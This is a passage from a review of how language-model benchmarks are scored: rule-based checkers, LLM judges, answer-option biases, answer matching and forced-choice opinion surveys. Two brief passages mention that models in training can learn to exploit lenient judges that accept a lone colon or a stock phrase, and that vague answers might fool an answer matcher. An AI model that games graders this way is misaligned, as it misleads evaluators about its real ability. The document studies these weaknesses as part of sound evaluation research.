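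In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four such rule-based checkers on 4,990 reference answers, rewritten in ways that could not change their mathematical meaning. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewriting it was supposed to handle, so the percentages do not cover exactly the same answers. Two settings of one software library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs they both judged. With that library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, and adding a final full stop was often enough to make it reject an answer. One checker also accepted wrong answers, such as 10,001 for 10,000, because it allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand.

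Real models do not produce all these variants equally often, so Xin's percentages are not estimates of how much a benchmark score would change. But studies of real answers also find that checkers reject many correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers used in training. On mathematics, rule-based checkers were almost always right when they accepted an answer, but they recognised only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they recognised 35% to 58%. The kind of formatting problem described in *TinyV* is therefore probably less serious for numbers than for answers in words.

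### Replacing the rule with a judge

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier research came from scoring rules like these. They tested four small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). For each of six benchmarks, they used 12 prompt templates that differed mostly in the instructions, the option labels and the requested answer format.

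The researchers first scored the answers with conventional methods. For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, they used log-likelihood scoring, but only on the open models. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, they counted the words that an answer shared with the reference. For MATH, a set of competition problems, they extracted the final expression and tested it for mathematical equivalence. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, had no rule-based scorer. The researchers then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the answers on all six benchmarks. It received the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the reference.

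The largest published change was for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The paper's text also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, but this must be an error, because 12 scores with that standard deviation cannot span more than about 2.5 points.

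Hua and colleagues also ranked the models under each template and averaged the rank correlation over all pairs of templates. The table compares the two scoring methods on the same models.

| Benchmark | Conventional rule | Models | Rank correlation, conventional rule | Rank correlation, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Log-likelihood | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | Log-likelihood | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
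| GPQA Diamond | Log-likelihood | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Word overlap | Llama-3.1 and 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | Extraction and equivalence test | All 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | None | All 7 | – | 0.81 |

The judge made the rankings steadier wherever the conventional rule was crude. Hua and colleagues report higher correlations for the judge on the multiple-choice benchmarks (0.90 to 0.95), but those include the three commercial models. On ARC-Challenge, the commercial models all scored well above the open ones, so the order between the two groups rarely changed and the correlation rose. Among the open models alone, the rankings on GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of GPQA, still changed a good deal, with an average correlation of 0.50. With four models, a single swap between neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so two templates typically disagreed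 by more than one such swap.

In the multiple-choice comparison, switching from log-likelihood scoring to the judge changes the scoring method and also lets the model write a reply. Some of the templates ask for a sentence such as "I have chosen option B", so a model that follows the instruction will not start with an option letter. Much of the improvement could therefore come from letting the model write, however the answer is scored. The MATH result also suggests this, since both methods scored written text there and a carefully built rule was as stable as the judge.

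Two older models behaved as Wang and colleagues' results would predict. Scoring with the judge cut the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised its average from 37% to 56%. The standard deviation for Mistral-7B started at only 3.9 points and fell to 1.0.

### How much of the sensitivity is an artefact

A judge that accepts too many wrong answers could make a model look steadier than it is. In the formula, if *r* and *f* stay fixed, the score changes by *r* − *f* times the change in the model's true accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on mathematics problems in which an LLM judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Here *r* − *f* is 0.838 − 0.336, or about 0.50, so a ten-point drop in true accuracy would lower the score by only about five points.

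Hua and colleagues' human check makes this an unlikely explanation for their own results. Three students graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, using one model per benchmark. The researchers compared the students' majority verdicts with the judge's using Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

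A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Overall, κ was 0.92. It was lowest on NarrativeQA (0.67), where the students also disagreed most with one another.

The students graded the model right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 on 73% of the sampled questions. Hua and colleagues read this as evidence that templates barely matter. On the other 27%, however, the students found that at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. On GPQA Diamond, that share was 48%.

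Hua and colleagues also report κ across the templates, treating each template as if it were a rater. With *n* templates, this converts into the share of variance that comes from the prompt, the measure called brittleness in *Brittlebench*:

brittleness = (1 − κ) × (*n* − 1) / *n*.

The last column below applies this conversion to their figures.

| Benchmark | Model graded | Same correctness under all 12 templates | κ across templates | Brittleness |
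|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% | 0.77 | 22% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% | 0.73 | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% | 0.67 | 30% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% | 0.73 | 25% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% | 0.79 | 20% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% | 0.79 | 19% |

These shares are well above zero, but lower than the one half typical of open models in *Brittlebench*, which used harsher changes to the prompt. Requiring the same result 12 times is a strict test, and a single change of template has a smaller effect. The κ for ARC-Challenge, combined with Gemma-2's accuracy of 90%, implies that switching between two random templates changes the correctness of about 4% of its answers. For GPQA Diamond, the same calculation gives at most 16%.

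These changes mostly cancel out in the average. Gemma-2's overall score on ARC-Challenge hardly moved, even though the result changed at least once on 14% of the sampled questions. The claim that sensitivity is mostly an artefact is therefore convincing for average scores on these benchmarks when the alternative is log-likelihood scoring, but much weaker for single answers and for rankings on hard questions. The templates were in clean, readable English, so the experiment doesn't show how much typos would still lower scores if a judge marked the answers.

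### Judges that have the answer key

A judge with a reference answer has a fairly easy task, because it mainly compares two answers, and recent results are mostly good. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, gave xAI's Grok 4.3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the verified answers and had both grade the same responses. They agreed on 97.6% of 2,634 responses (κ = 0.95). The study's main effect on this sample was a drop of 15.0 points with one judge and 15.2 with the other. *AutoVerifier* (2026) reports 93.05% average accuracy on four benchmarks for a judge that learns from its recurring mistakes. It traces some errors to unwritten conventions, such as how much rounding is acceptable.

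Judges can agree and still be wrong, because they can make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges' errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) identifies one cause of shared errors. If the reference omits an acceptable answer, every judge that relies on it may reject that answer, and averaging over judges won't help.

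Judges can be too strict or too lenient. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, compared a judge with two human raters and gave all three the official answers. The judge agreed with the humans on 88.3% of the responses. It rejected 10.8% of the responses that the humans had accepted, often because they were right but not specific enough, and accepted only 0.9% that the humans had rejected. The model therefore scored 62.1% with the judge and 72.0% with the humans. Other judges are too lenient, like the one in the mathematics test above. Gupta and Joshi also describe judges that accept a lone colon or a stock opening phrase as an answer. This matters most in training, where a model can learn to exploit it, but it could also affect evaluations in which models sometimes return empty or truncated replies.

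A judge may also grade by its own knowledge instead of the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the new reference was a random answer of the same type, and to 77.1% when it was a plausible one. The judges often rejected replies that matched the reference exactly. The problem almost disappeared when the false reference agreed with the judge's own knowledge, so it was not caused by a failure to understand the task.

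Newer judges did much better. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the random replacements. Qwen-3-30B fell to 49.3%, while the version that reasons before answering fell only to 85.2%. But asking GPT-4o to think step by step increased its drop on the same test from 48.7 to 66.2 points. Most answer keys are not deliberately wrong, so these numbers overstate the problem for an ordinary benchmark. They are more relevant where the key is out of date or describes a fictional world, and they are a reason to check old results that used GPT-4o as a judge.

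### Rewording the judge's prompt

An LLM judge has a prompt too, and its verdicts might depend on how the evaluator words it. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (*JudgeSense*, 2026) tested this, partly in response to Hua and colleagues. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two wordings of the prompt, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They ran each wording twice and subtracted the disagreement between identical runs, so that random variation would not count as sensitivity. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and the loss when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 was about three times the next largest. The judges had no reference answer on any of these tasks.

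*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) did include grading against a reference. The study tested five judge models with five wordings of each judge prompt. When the judges rated the correctness of answers from 1 to 5, agreement across wordings ranged from κ = 0.20 for one judge to 0.85 for another. When a judge ranked four models on SQuAD v2, a reading test, changing the wording altered the models' positions in 43.3% of comparisons. Small changes in ratings would easily reorder four models of similar quality, so this figure alone does not show that the ratings changed much.

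After correcting for chance agreement, yes-or-no verdicts were no more consistent than ratings on a scale. The original wording matched the majority of the five wordings 94.7% of the time for yes-or-no verdicts and 44.0% for ratings, but part of that gap is due to chance, since two judges with only two options will often agree by accident. The verdicts were also about the quality of conversations, so neither study tested the judgement that Hua and colleagues used, which was whether an answer matched a reference. The best evidence on that kind of judgement is their own check with a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, which gave nearly the same averages on ARC-Challenge.

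Hua and colleagues kept the judge's prompt fixed within each benchmark. A wording that made the judge stricter could lower the scores under all 12 templates together, and the standard deviation across templates might not change. A small spread across templates is therefore weak evidence of how much the whole set of scores depends on the judge. An evaluator can test this without running the model again by saving its answers and regrading them with a reworded judge prompt.

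## What answer options do to tests of knowledge

Even with a better scoring rule that lets the evaluator read every answer correctly, the answer options in the prompt can distort a score. A model may favour a letter or a position regardless of the option's content. The options may contain clues that let a model find the answer without the question. A model that reasons before answering can also work backwards from the options, ruling some out or checking each one against the question. A letter preference mainly makes individual answers unstable, while clues and working backwards mainly raise scores.

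### Preference for a letter or position

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) puts the correct answer to every MMLU question under A, then B, then C, then D, and compares the four scores. A model that ignored position would score the same each time. The table shows the gap between each model's scores at its best and worst positions, in percentage points. The last column gives the language with the largest gap on a smaller set of questions in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish.

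| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five solved examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning, worst other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 20.1 (Spanish) |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 29.5 (Arabic) |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 7.0 (Spanish) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 12.4 (Japanese) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 (Japanese) |
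| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 (Chinese) |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less biased. The smallest model is clearly the worst, but above that size, larger models did not always have smaller gaps. When answering directly, Qwen3 235B had a larger gap than Qwen3 32B, and DeepSeek-V4 had a larger one than its predecessor. Reasoning helped more reliably in English, where it brought every gap in the table to about five points or less. It helped less in other languages. GPT-5.2's gap in Chinese is hard to explain, since its gaps in the other three languages were six points or less.

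MMLU spreads its correct answers evenly over the four letters, so a model that picks A whenever it is unsure gains on some questions and loses on others, and its average score is not much inflated. An uneven answer key is more likely to inflate scores. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that models writing their own multiple-choice questions tend to put the correct answer under certain letters (A for Llama models, B for Qwen3 and DeepSeek) and rarely under D. If the options in such a test aren't shuffled, a model that prefers the same letter scores higher without knowing more.

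Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, showed that a single bias score can hide very different behaviour. They tested 41 versions of open-weight models on 12 benchmarks and asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once under every letter. If a model sticks to one option, its answers land once on each letter. Only questions on which its choice changes can make the letter totals uneven, which gives an exact formula:

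unevenness of all answers = flip rate × skew.

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes. The skew is a standard deviation that measures how unevenly the answers to those questions fall across the letters.

Suppose one model changes its choice on 40% of the questions when the options are reordered, and spreads those answers 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% over A to D. The skew is 5 points, so the unevenness is 0.40 × 5 = 2 points. A second model changes its choice on only 10% of the questions but spreads those answers 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%. Its skew is 20 points, so the unevenness is 0.10 × 20 = 2 points. The two models get the same bias score, although reordering changes four times as many of the first model's answers.

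More accurate models had much lower flip rates (rank correlation −0.95), and flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities, so option order matters most when a model is unsure.

Ok and colleagues also compared two corrections. Without correction, moving every correct answer to one letter could change accuracy by 16.7 points on average. Dividing each letter's probability by the model's estimated preference for that letter cut this to 9.6 points but left the flip rate unchanged. Asking each question in the given order and in reverse, then multiplying each option's two probabilities, cut it to 8.2 points and removed about a third of the flips. But this correction raised accuracy by only 2.8 points, while the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points. These figures come from first-token scoring, so they may not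 carry over to chatbots that write out their reasoning.

### Answering without the question

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not seen in training. The last column below shows how much of the gap between guessing and a perfect score the model closed, computed as (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*) for *k* options.

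| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations of a text) | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (a corrected part of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 91% |

The answer options in the revised tests gave away more about the correct answer than those in the originals. GoldenSwag was designed to reduce the known problems of HellaSwag, and MMLU-Pro adds wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo to make the test harder.

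These results show that correct and incorrect options differ in ways a model can learn, but not that an ordinary model relies on those differences when it can also read the question. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Raman and colleagues also gave only the options to models without this training, and nearly all of those that don't reason at length gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's. The training probably taught Qwen3-4B to recognise how GPT-4 Turbo writes a wrong answer.

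A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may also be using real knowledge. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options and read some of their written reasoning. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of questions correctly on ARC, the school science benchmark. Some of the reasoning was shallow, as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number in the list. More often, models recalled facts about the options, looked for what the options had in common, or guessed the missing question and answered that. When a model guessed the question and answered correctly on ARC, its guess matched the real question's meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered incorrectly.

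Working out a question from its answer options takes some of the knowledge the test is meant to measure. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and the models may have seen these questions in training.

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, applied this distinction in an audit of 12 benchmarks. They flagged a question only if a majority vote of three leading models got it right from the options alone and the question guessed from the options did not match the real one. On TruthfulQA, the models could answer 83% of the questions from the options, but the audit flagged only 6%. The 6% figure is approximate because the LLM judge that compared the guessed and real questions agreed only moderately with human annotators (κ = 0.61). Across the 12 benchmarks, ten models given the full questions scored about the same on flagged questions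 as on the others. Accuracy from the options alone therefore seems a poor measure of how much clues in the options inflate ordinary scores.

### Reasoning before and after the options appear

Options can also help a model that has read the question. Asked which value of *x* satisfies 3*x* + 7 = 31, a model can try each listed number instead of solving the equation. To measure such gains, Raman and colleagues tested 27 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o3, on 15 benchmarks. They varied when the options appeared:

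- **Options first:** the model sees the question and the options, reasons, and picks a letter.
- **No options:** the model sees only the question, reasons, and writes its own answer.
- **Options last:** the model reasons from the question alone, then sees the options and picks a letter.

They also tested the options without the question, and versions of these formats with a "none of the above" option.

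Raman and colleagues report that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options first than with no options, and that the gap was larger still for reasoning models. This can't hold for every leading model, since o3 scored 77% without options and so could gain at most 23 points. Some of any such gap is also just guessing, and the researchers' measure of exploitation removes this part. For a test with *k* options, let *A*_MC be the accuracy with the options first and *A*_FT the accuracy with no options (free text). Then

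*E* = (*A*_MC − 1/*k*) − *A*_FT × (*k* − 1)/*k*.

Suppose a model scores 80% with four options and 60% without. Then *E* = (0.80 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, or 10 points. Equivalently, a model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70, and the actual score is 10 points higher.

"Exploitation" need not involve a trick, because partial knowledge can produce the same score. If the model can rule out two wrong options on every question it can't answer in free form, it guesses between the remaining two and scores 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.80.

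*E* also depends on how well the evaluator grades the free answers. Raman and colleagues used a program that compares numbers and formulas, and kept only questions whose reference answers the program could read. If the program marked one in ten correct answers wrong, the model's true accuracy without options would be 67%, and *E* would fall from 10 points to 5.

The options-last format tests whether the gain comes from seeing the options while reasoning. Raman and colleagues could test this properly only on models that can reply with a single letter, including Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off for the second step. They subtracted what each model could score from the options alone, and gave credit in the options-last format if either the free answer or the chosen letter was correct. All but one of these models still did better with the options first.

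From this, they conclude that multiple choice remains a good proxy for "downstream" performance if models reason only before they see the options. They measure downstream performance as accuracy on the same questions without options, so the result does not show that the test predicts how well a model helps real users. The condition is also hard to meet with current reasoning models, which start reasoning again when the options appear.

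Choosing the option closest to a wrong result accounts for only part of the gain from answer options. When a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, it had picked the option nearest to its free-form answer about 23% of the time, compared with above 80% for two small Gemma models. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports that newer models also often calculated a wrong value and then selected the nearest option, in the clearest cases after stating that their result was not listed. Options still raised scores by 12 to 27 points after scores were corrected for guessing and questions with faulty answer keys were removed.

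### Adding "none of the above"

If a model can find the answer by elimination, removing the correct option should make the question harder. Raman and colleagues replaced one option in every question with "No other option is correct". In a four-option test, the new option was the right answer to a quarter of the questions and replaced a wrong option in the rest.

When models saw only the options, their scores moved towards chance, and the reasoning models' lead over the others shrank from 12.6 points to 5.3. Reasoning models chose the new option 56% of the time, often because they suspected a trick question, so part of the drop has little to do with missing clues.

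When reasoning models also had the question, most lost between 2 and 15 points. DeepSeek R1 70B chose "none" in 58% of the cases where "none" was correct and in 6% of the cases where another option was correct. Raman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model picks "none" selectively, when its own result matches no other option. But in the other 42% of cases where "none" was correct, the model chose a wrong answer.

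### How much options change scores and rankings

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (May 2026) gives some support to multiple choice. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots with web search about events that the BBC had just reported, and their main test gave five options per question. As a check, they also asked one day's questions without options, which gave 850 pairs of answers, and had three LLM judges grade the free-form answers.

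Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70.2% to 71.1% without, depending on the judge. About 10 points of this 16- or 17-point gap remain after correcting for guessing with the formula above. Options thus overstated the chatbots' accuracy, most of all for the weakest, GPT-4o-mini, whose score dropped 22 points without them. Gemini 3 Pro's score dropped the least (11 points). The chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats, but six models and a single day of news are a small sample for a claim about rankings.

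Guessing can also account for much of the inflation. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) removed the options from GPQA Diamond, and the average accuracy of 11 leading models fell from 66% to 51%. Models that knew 51% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would average 63%, so the options added about 3 points beyond guessing. The best score fell from 91% to 77%, a gain from the options of about 8 points beyond guessing.

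Guessing alone can't explain some larger drops. In *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of knowledge about medical scanners, models scored 88% to 95% with options and 14% to 30% without them on questions about operating one manufacturer's machines. Even if a model that knew 30% of the answers could always narrow the rest to two options, guessing between them would raise its score only to about 65%. The models could apparently recognise many facts that they could not recall, although some questions may also be too vague without their options.

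Answer options sometimes lead models to a wrong answer. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) tested five commercial models on long recordings. In 19% of cases, a model was right only with options, and in 6% it was right only without them. On one question, all five models answered correctly without options, but four chose a more dramatic wrong answer when given the options.

A stable multiple-choice score can hide damage to a model. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) examined models that researchers had pruned (made smaller by removing some parameters). As a share of the accuracy each format had to lose, free answers lost 21% on average, while multiple-choice scores lost only 5%.

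### Matching free answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues propose a replacement called answer matching. The model sees only the question and writes its own answer. A second model, the matcher, checks whether that answer means the same as a reference answer, as the LLM judge did in Hua and colleagues' experiment.

They first tried it on hard problems from MATH, where a rule-based checker could supply the true grades. They measured agreement using Scott's π, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's κ does. The table shows how well each method's verdicts on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the true grades of its free-form answers.

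| Method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 as matcher, with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as matcher, with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Verification: the model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Likelihood: the most probable option when the prompt has only the question | 0.07 |

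The model's overall accuracy was about 50% under verification and 52% under answer matching, but the two methods often gave different results on individual questions.

The figure for multiple choice is low partly because the true grades used as the standard are for free answers, while in a multiple-choice test the model picks an option. A π of 0.26 shows that picking an option is a poor substitute for writing an answer, not that multiple-choice tests grade the chosen options badly.

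For questions with answers in words, human graders compared the responses of four leading models with the reference answers. The results cover 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as two humans agreed with each other, and even the small Qwen3-4B came close. Both the humans and the matchers relied on the reference answer, so this check can't reveal errors in the reference. The grading procedure in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* could help with outdated references, because the judge consults separately retrieved facts when an answer doesn't match.

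Chandak and colleagues evaluated 17 models and found that answer matching cost no more than multiple choice. Most of the cost came from generating the models' responses, which were longer when the questions included answer options. Given options, a model typically solved the problem first and, if its answer was not listed, tried again or went through the options one by one.

Changing the format also changed the rankings. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs fell considerably, while several commercial chat models, such as GPT-4o mini, rose. Scores on GPQA Diamond dropped by more than 20 points, and the best was 60%. With only 126 questions, the standard error of such a score is about four points, so small changes of rank there mean little. Chandak and colleagues marked the statistically significant changes separately, and the rankings stayed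 much the same with three different matchers. The order of the six news chatbots was stable, but this result shows that such stability is not guaranteed.

A model could in theory fool the matcher with a vague answer or several answers at once. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) reports that wordy, vague or conflicting answers generally did not help, but it did not test attacks optimised against a particular matcher. Chandak and colleagues suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score, so that a score that is unusually high only under answer matching would raise suspicion.

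### Questions that need their options

Many benchmark questions don't work without their answer options. Some refer to the list, some don't make clear what kind of answer is needed or how detailed it should be, and others have several correct answers, only one of which is listed. Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of their questions when they kept only those that were specific enough and had a single correct answer. The remaining questions leaned towards science and mathematics, so comparing formats on them provides less evidence about law or history.

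Raman and colleagues give a legal example in which the options combine an answer with a reason: "State law, because X" or "State law, because Y". The question does not ask for a reason, so their program could not grade a free answer. A judge would need a reference that covered every acceptable reason. Chandak and colleagues recommend other methods for translation, summaries and mathematical proofs, since a single reference answer can't represent all good responses.

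Some evaluations aim to test how well a model chooses between given options, as it does in normal use when it ranks search results or compares two draft answers. Balepur and colleagues therefore want to keep multiple choice for tests of comparison and reading comprehension, and to use free-form answers for most other purposes.

### Proposals to repair multiple choice

The same position paper borrows several fixes from educational testing. One is to keep the options but require an explanation. In the paper's example, a model is asked what heat, light and sound are all forms of. It picks "fuel", but its explanation correctly says that they are forms of energy. An evaluator who reads the explanation can see that the model knew the fact and chose the wrong letter. However, this method requires someone to grade the explanations.

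Evaluators can also deduct points for wrong answers and let the model abstain. With four options, deducting one third of a point per wrong answer gives blind guessing an expected score of zero, since 1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0. A model that can rule out two wrong options still benefits from guessing, gaining an average of 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3 of a point per guess.

Contrast sets control for clues in the options. The evaluator writes two questions with the same options but different correct answers. For example, with the options "the sun" and "rain", one question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the other asks which of the two increases moisture. A model that ignores the question and picks the same option both times gets exactly one right.

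Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, helps to find bad questions. In a common version, the probability that a model with skill θ answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose only one model answers each of two questions correctly, the strongest model in one case and the weakest in the other. The success rates are equal, but the second question probably has a mistake in it. A negative *a* exposes such questions, because it means that better models do worse on them.

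Balepur and colleagues also recommend writing questions by the rules teachers use for exams. The *BenchMarker* audit used LLM judges to check questions against 19 of these rules, such as having only one correct answer and making the wrong options plausible. On average, ten models scored 75% on questions that broke at least two rules and 83% on the rest. Badly written questions can therefore lower scores, counteracting the inflation from clues and elimination. When Balepur and colleagues removed the questions with writing errors, some models moved by up to two places in the ranking.

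Repairs can introduce new faults. The audit estimated that the share of questions with a "wrong" option that was correct rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. In one MMLU-Pro question about the change in an element's atomic number, the correct answer is "zero", and an added wrong option reads "does not change". When GPT-5.2 rewrote a sample of questions from TruthfulQA, it cut the share with at least two writing errors from 97% to 64% but added a new error to 56% of the questions.

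## How forced choice changes measured values and opinions

The answer options on an opinion question, and the instruction to pick one, can change which views a researcher attributes to the model. Röttger and colleagues described this problem in 2024 using the Political Compass Test. The test has 62 single-sentence propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", on six topics that include the economy, religion and sex. Weighted sums of the answers give a score between −10 and 10 on an economic scale (left to right) and a social scale (libertarian to authoritarian).

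### What earlier studies had done

Röttger and colleagues found 12 papers, published between January 2023 and February 2024, that gave the Political Compass Test to a language model. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options. One paper described this as offering the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". Another repeated each question up to ten times until the model gave a valid answer, and picked an answer at random if it never did. Random answers average near the centre of the compass, so this procedure would make a model that usually declines to answer look moderate.

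All 12 papers tested a version of GPT-3.5, and only five also tested other models. Only three did any robustness checks beyond repeating the same prompt. In one of those, GPT-3.5 stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant when the researchers negated the propositions, but moved much closer to the centre. A respondent with settled views should land in about the same place on both versions once the scorer reverses the answers to the negated propositions.

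### Four experiments

Röttger and colleagues ran their own tests on ten chat models from 2023 at a temperature of zero. In the first experiment, they showed the models each proposition with its four options and no instruction to choose. In the second, they added one of four instructions of increasing pressure. The first asked the model to answer only with the label, and the second told it to pick one of the four options. The third added that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the fourth that the user would lose both their job and their grandmother. The researchers counted an answer as valid if it picked a single option.

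| Model | Valid answers without pressure | Effect of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (two versions) | 0% | Few or no valid answers under any instruction |
| GPT-3.5 (two versions) | 0% and 1.6% | At least 80.6% valid |
| Zephyr 7B | 0% | Most valid answers under the mildest instruction |
| Llama 2 (three sizes) | 6.5% to 45.2% | Complied with plain instructions, but stopped when the prompt mentioned bad consequences |
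| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% valid under every instruction |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 71.0% | Most valid answers under the mildest instruction |

Few of the invalid answers were refusals. Two of the researchers labelled 100 of them and found that 95 contained a statement that the model could not express an opinion, typically because it was an AI. But 63 gave arguments for both sides, 22 gave arguments for one side, and only 6 refused to answer. The 22 one-sided replies suggest that the matching rule also discarded some answers that visibly favored a position.

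Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only under pressure, that side is a poor basis for conclusions about the model. A defender of forced choice could reply that people who tick "don't know" often lean one way too, and that pressing them reveals which way. To apply that defence to a language model, a researcher would need evidence that the forced answer predicts something outside the questionnaire. Forcing a choice can also make models harder to compare, because an instruction that got complete answers from one Mistral model got almost none from Llama 2. A researcher who wants complete data from both has to use different prompts.

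For the third experiment, the researchers kept the two models that gave the most valid answers, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B v0.1. They changed only the opening question, using ten wordings such as "What is your view on the following proposition" and "How do you perceive the following proposition". Mistral moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5), and GPT-3.5 from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Both shifts are about three points long, which is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for 2020. Every wording still put both models in the left-libertarian quadrant, but their positions within it were too unstable to compare.

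In the last experiment, Röttger and colleagues removed the answer options. They used ten new prompts to ask for an opinion on each proposition in a setting such as a blog post, a podcast or a newspaper commentary. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. Its labels matched those of two human annotators on 99% to 100% of 200 sampled texts.

| Number of propositions, out of 62 | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
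|---|---|---|
| Contradictory answers across ten multiple-choice prompts | 23 | 14 |
| Contradictory answers across ten free-form prompts | 13 | 10 |
| Mostly agreed in multiple choice, mostly disagreed in free form | 19 | 23 |
| Mostly disagreed in multiple choice, mostly agreed in free form | 0 | 0 |

The model's position on about a third of the propositions depended on the type of format. Free-form answers varied somewhat less across prompts but were still far from stable.

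To keep the comparison with multiple choice fair, the researchers also told the models in the free-form prompts to clearly agree or disagree. The experiment therefore shows the effect of removing the answer options while still pressing the models to take a stance.

### Why every change ran in one direction

No answers changed from disagreement under forced choice to agreement in free-form writing. At least a few should have if free-form writing simply let a model express its views more accurately. A simpler explanation is that the models tended to agree under forced choice, or to disagree in free-form writing, whatever the proposition was about. Survey researchers call a tendency to agree with any statement acquiescence.

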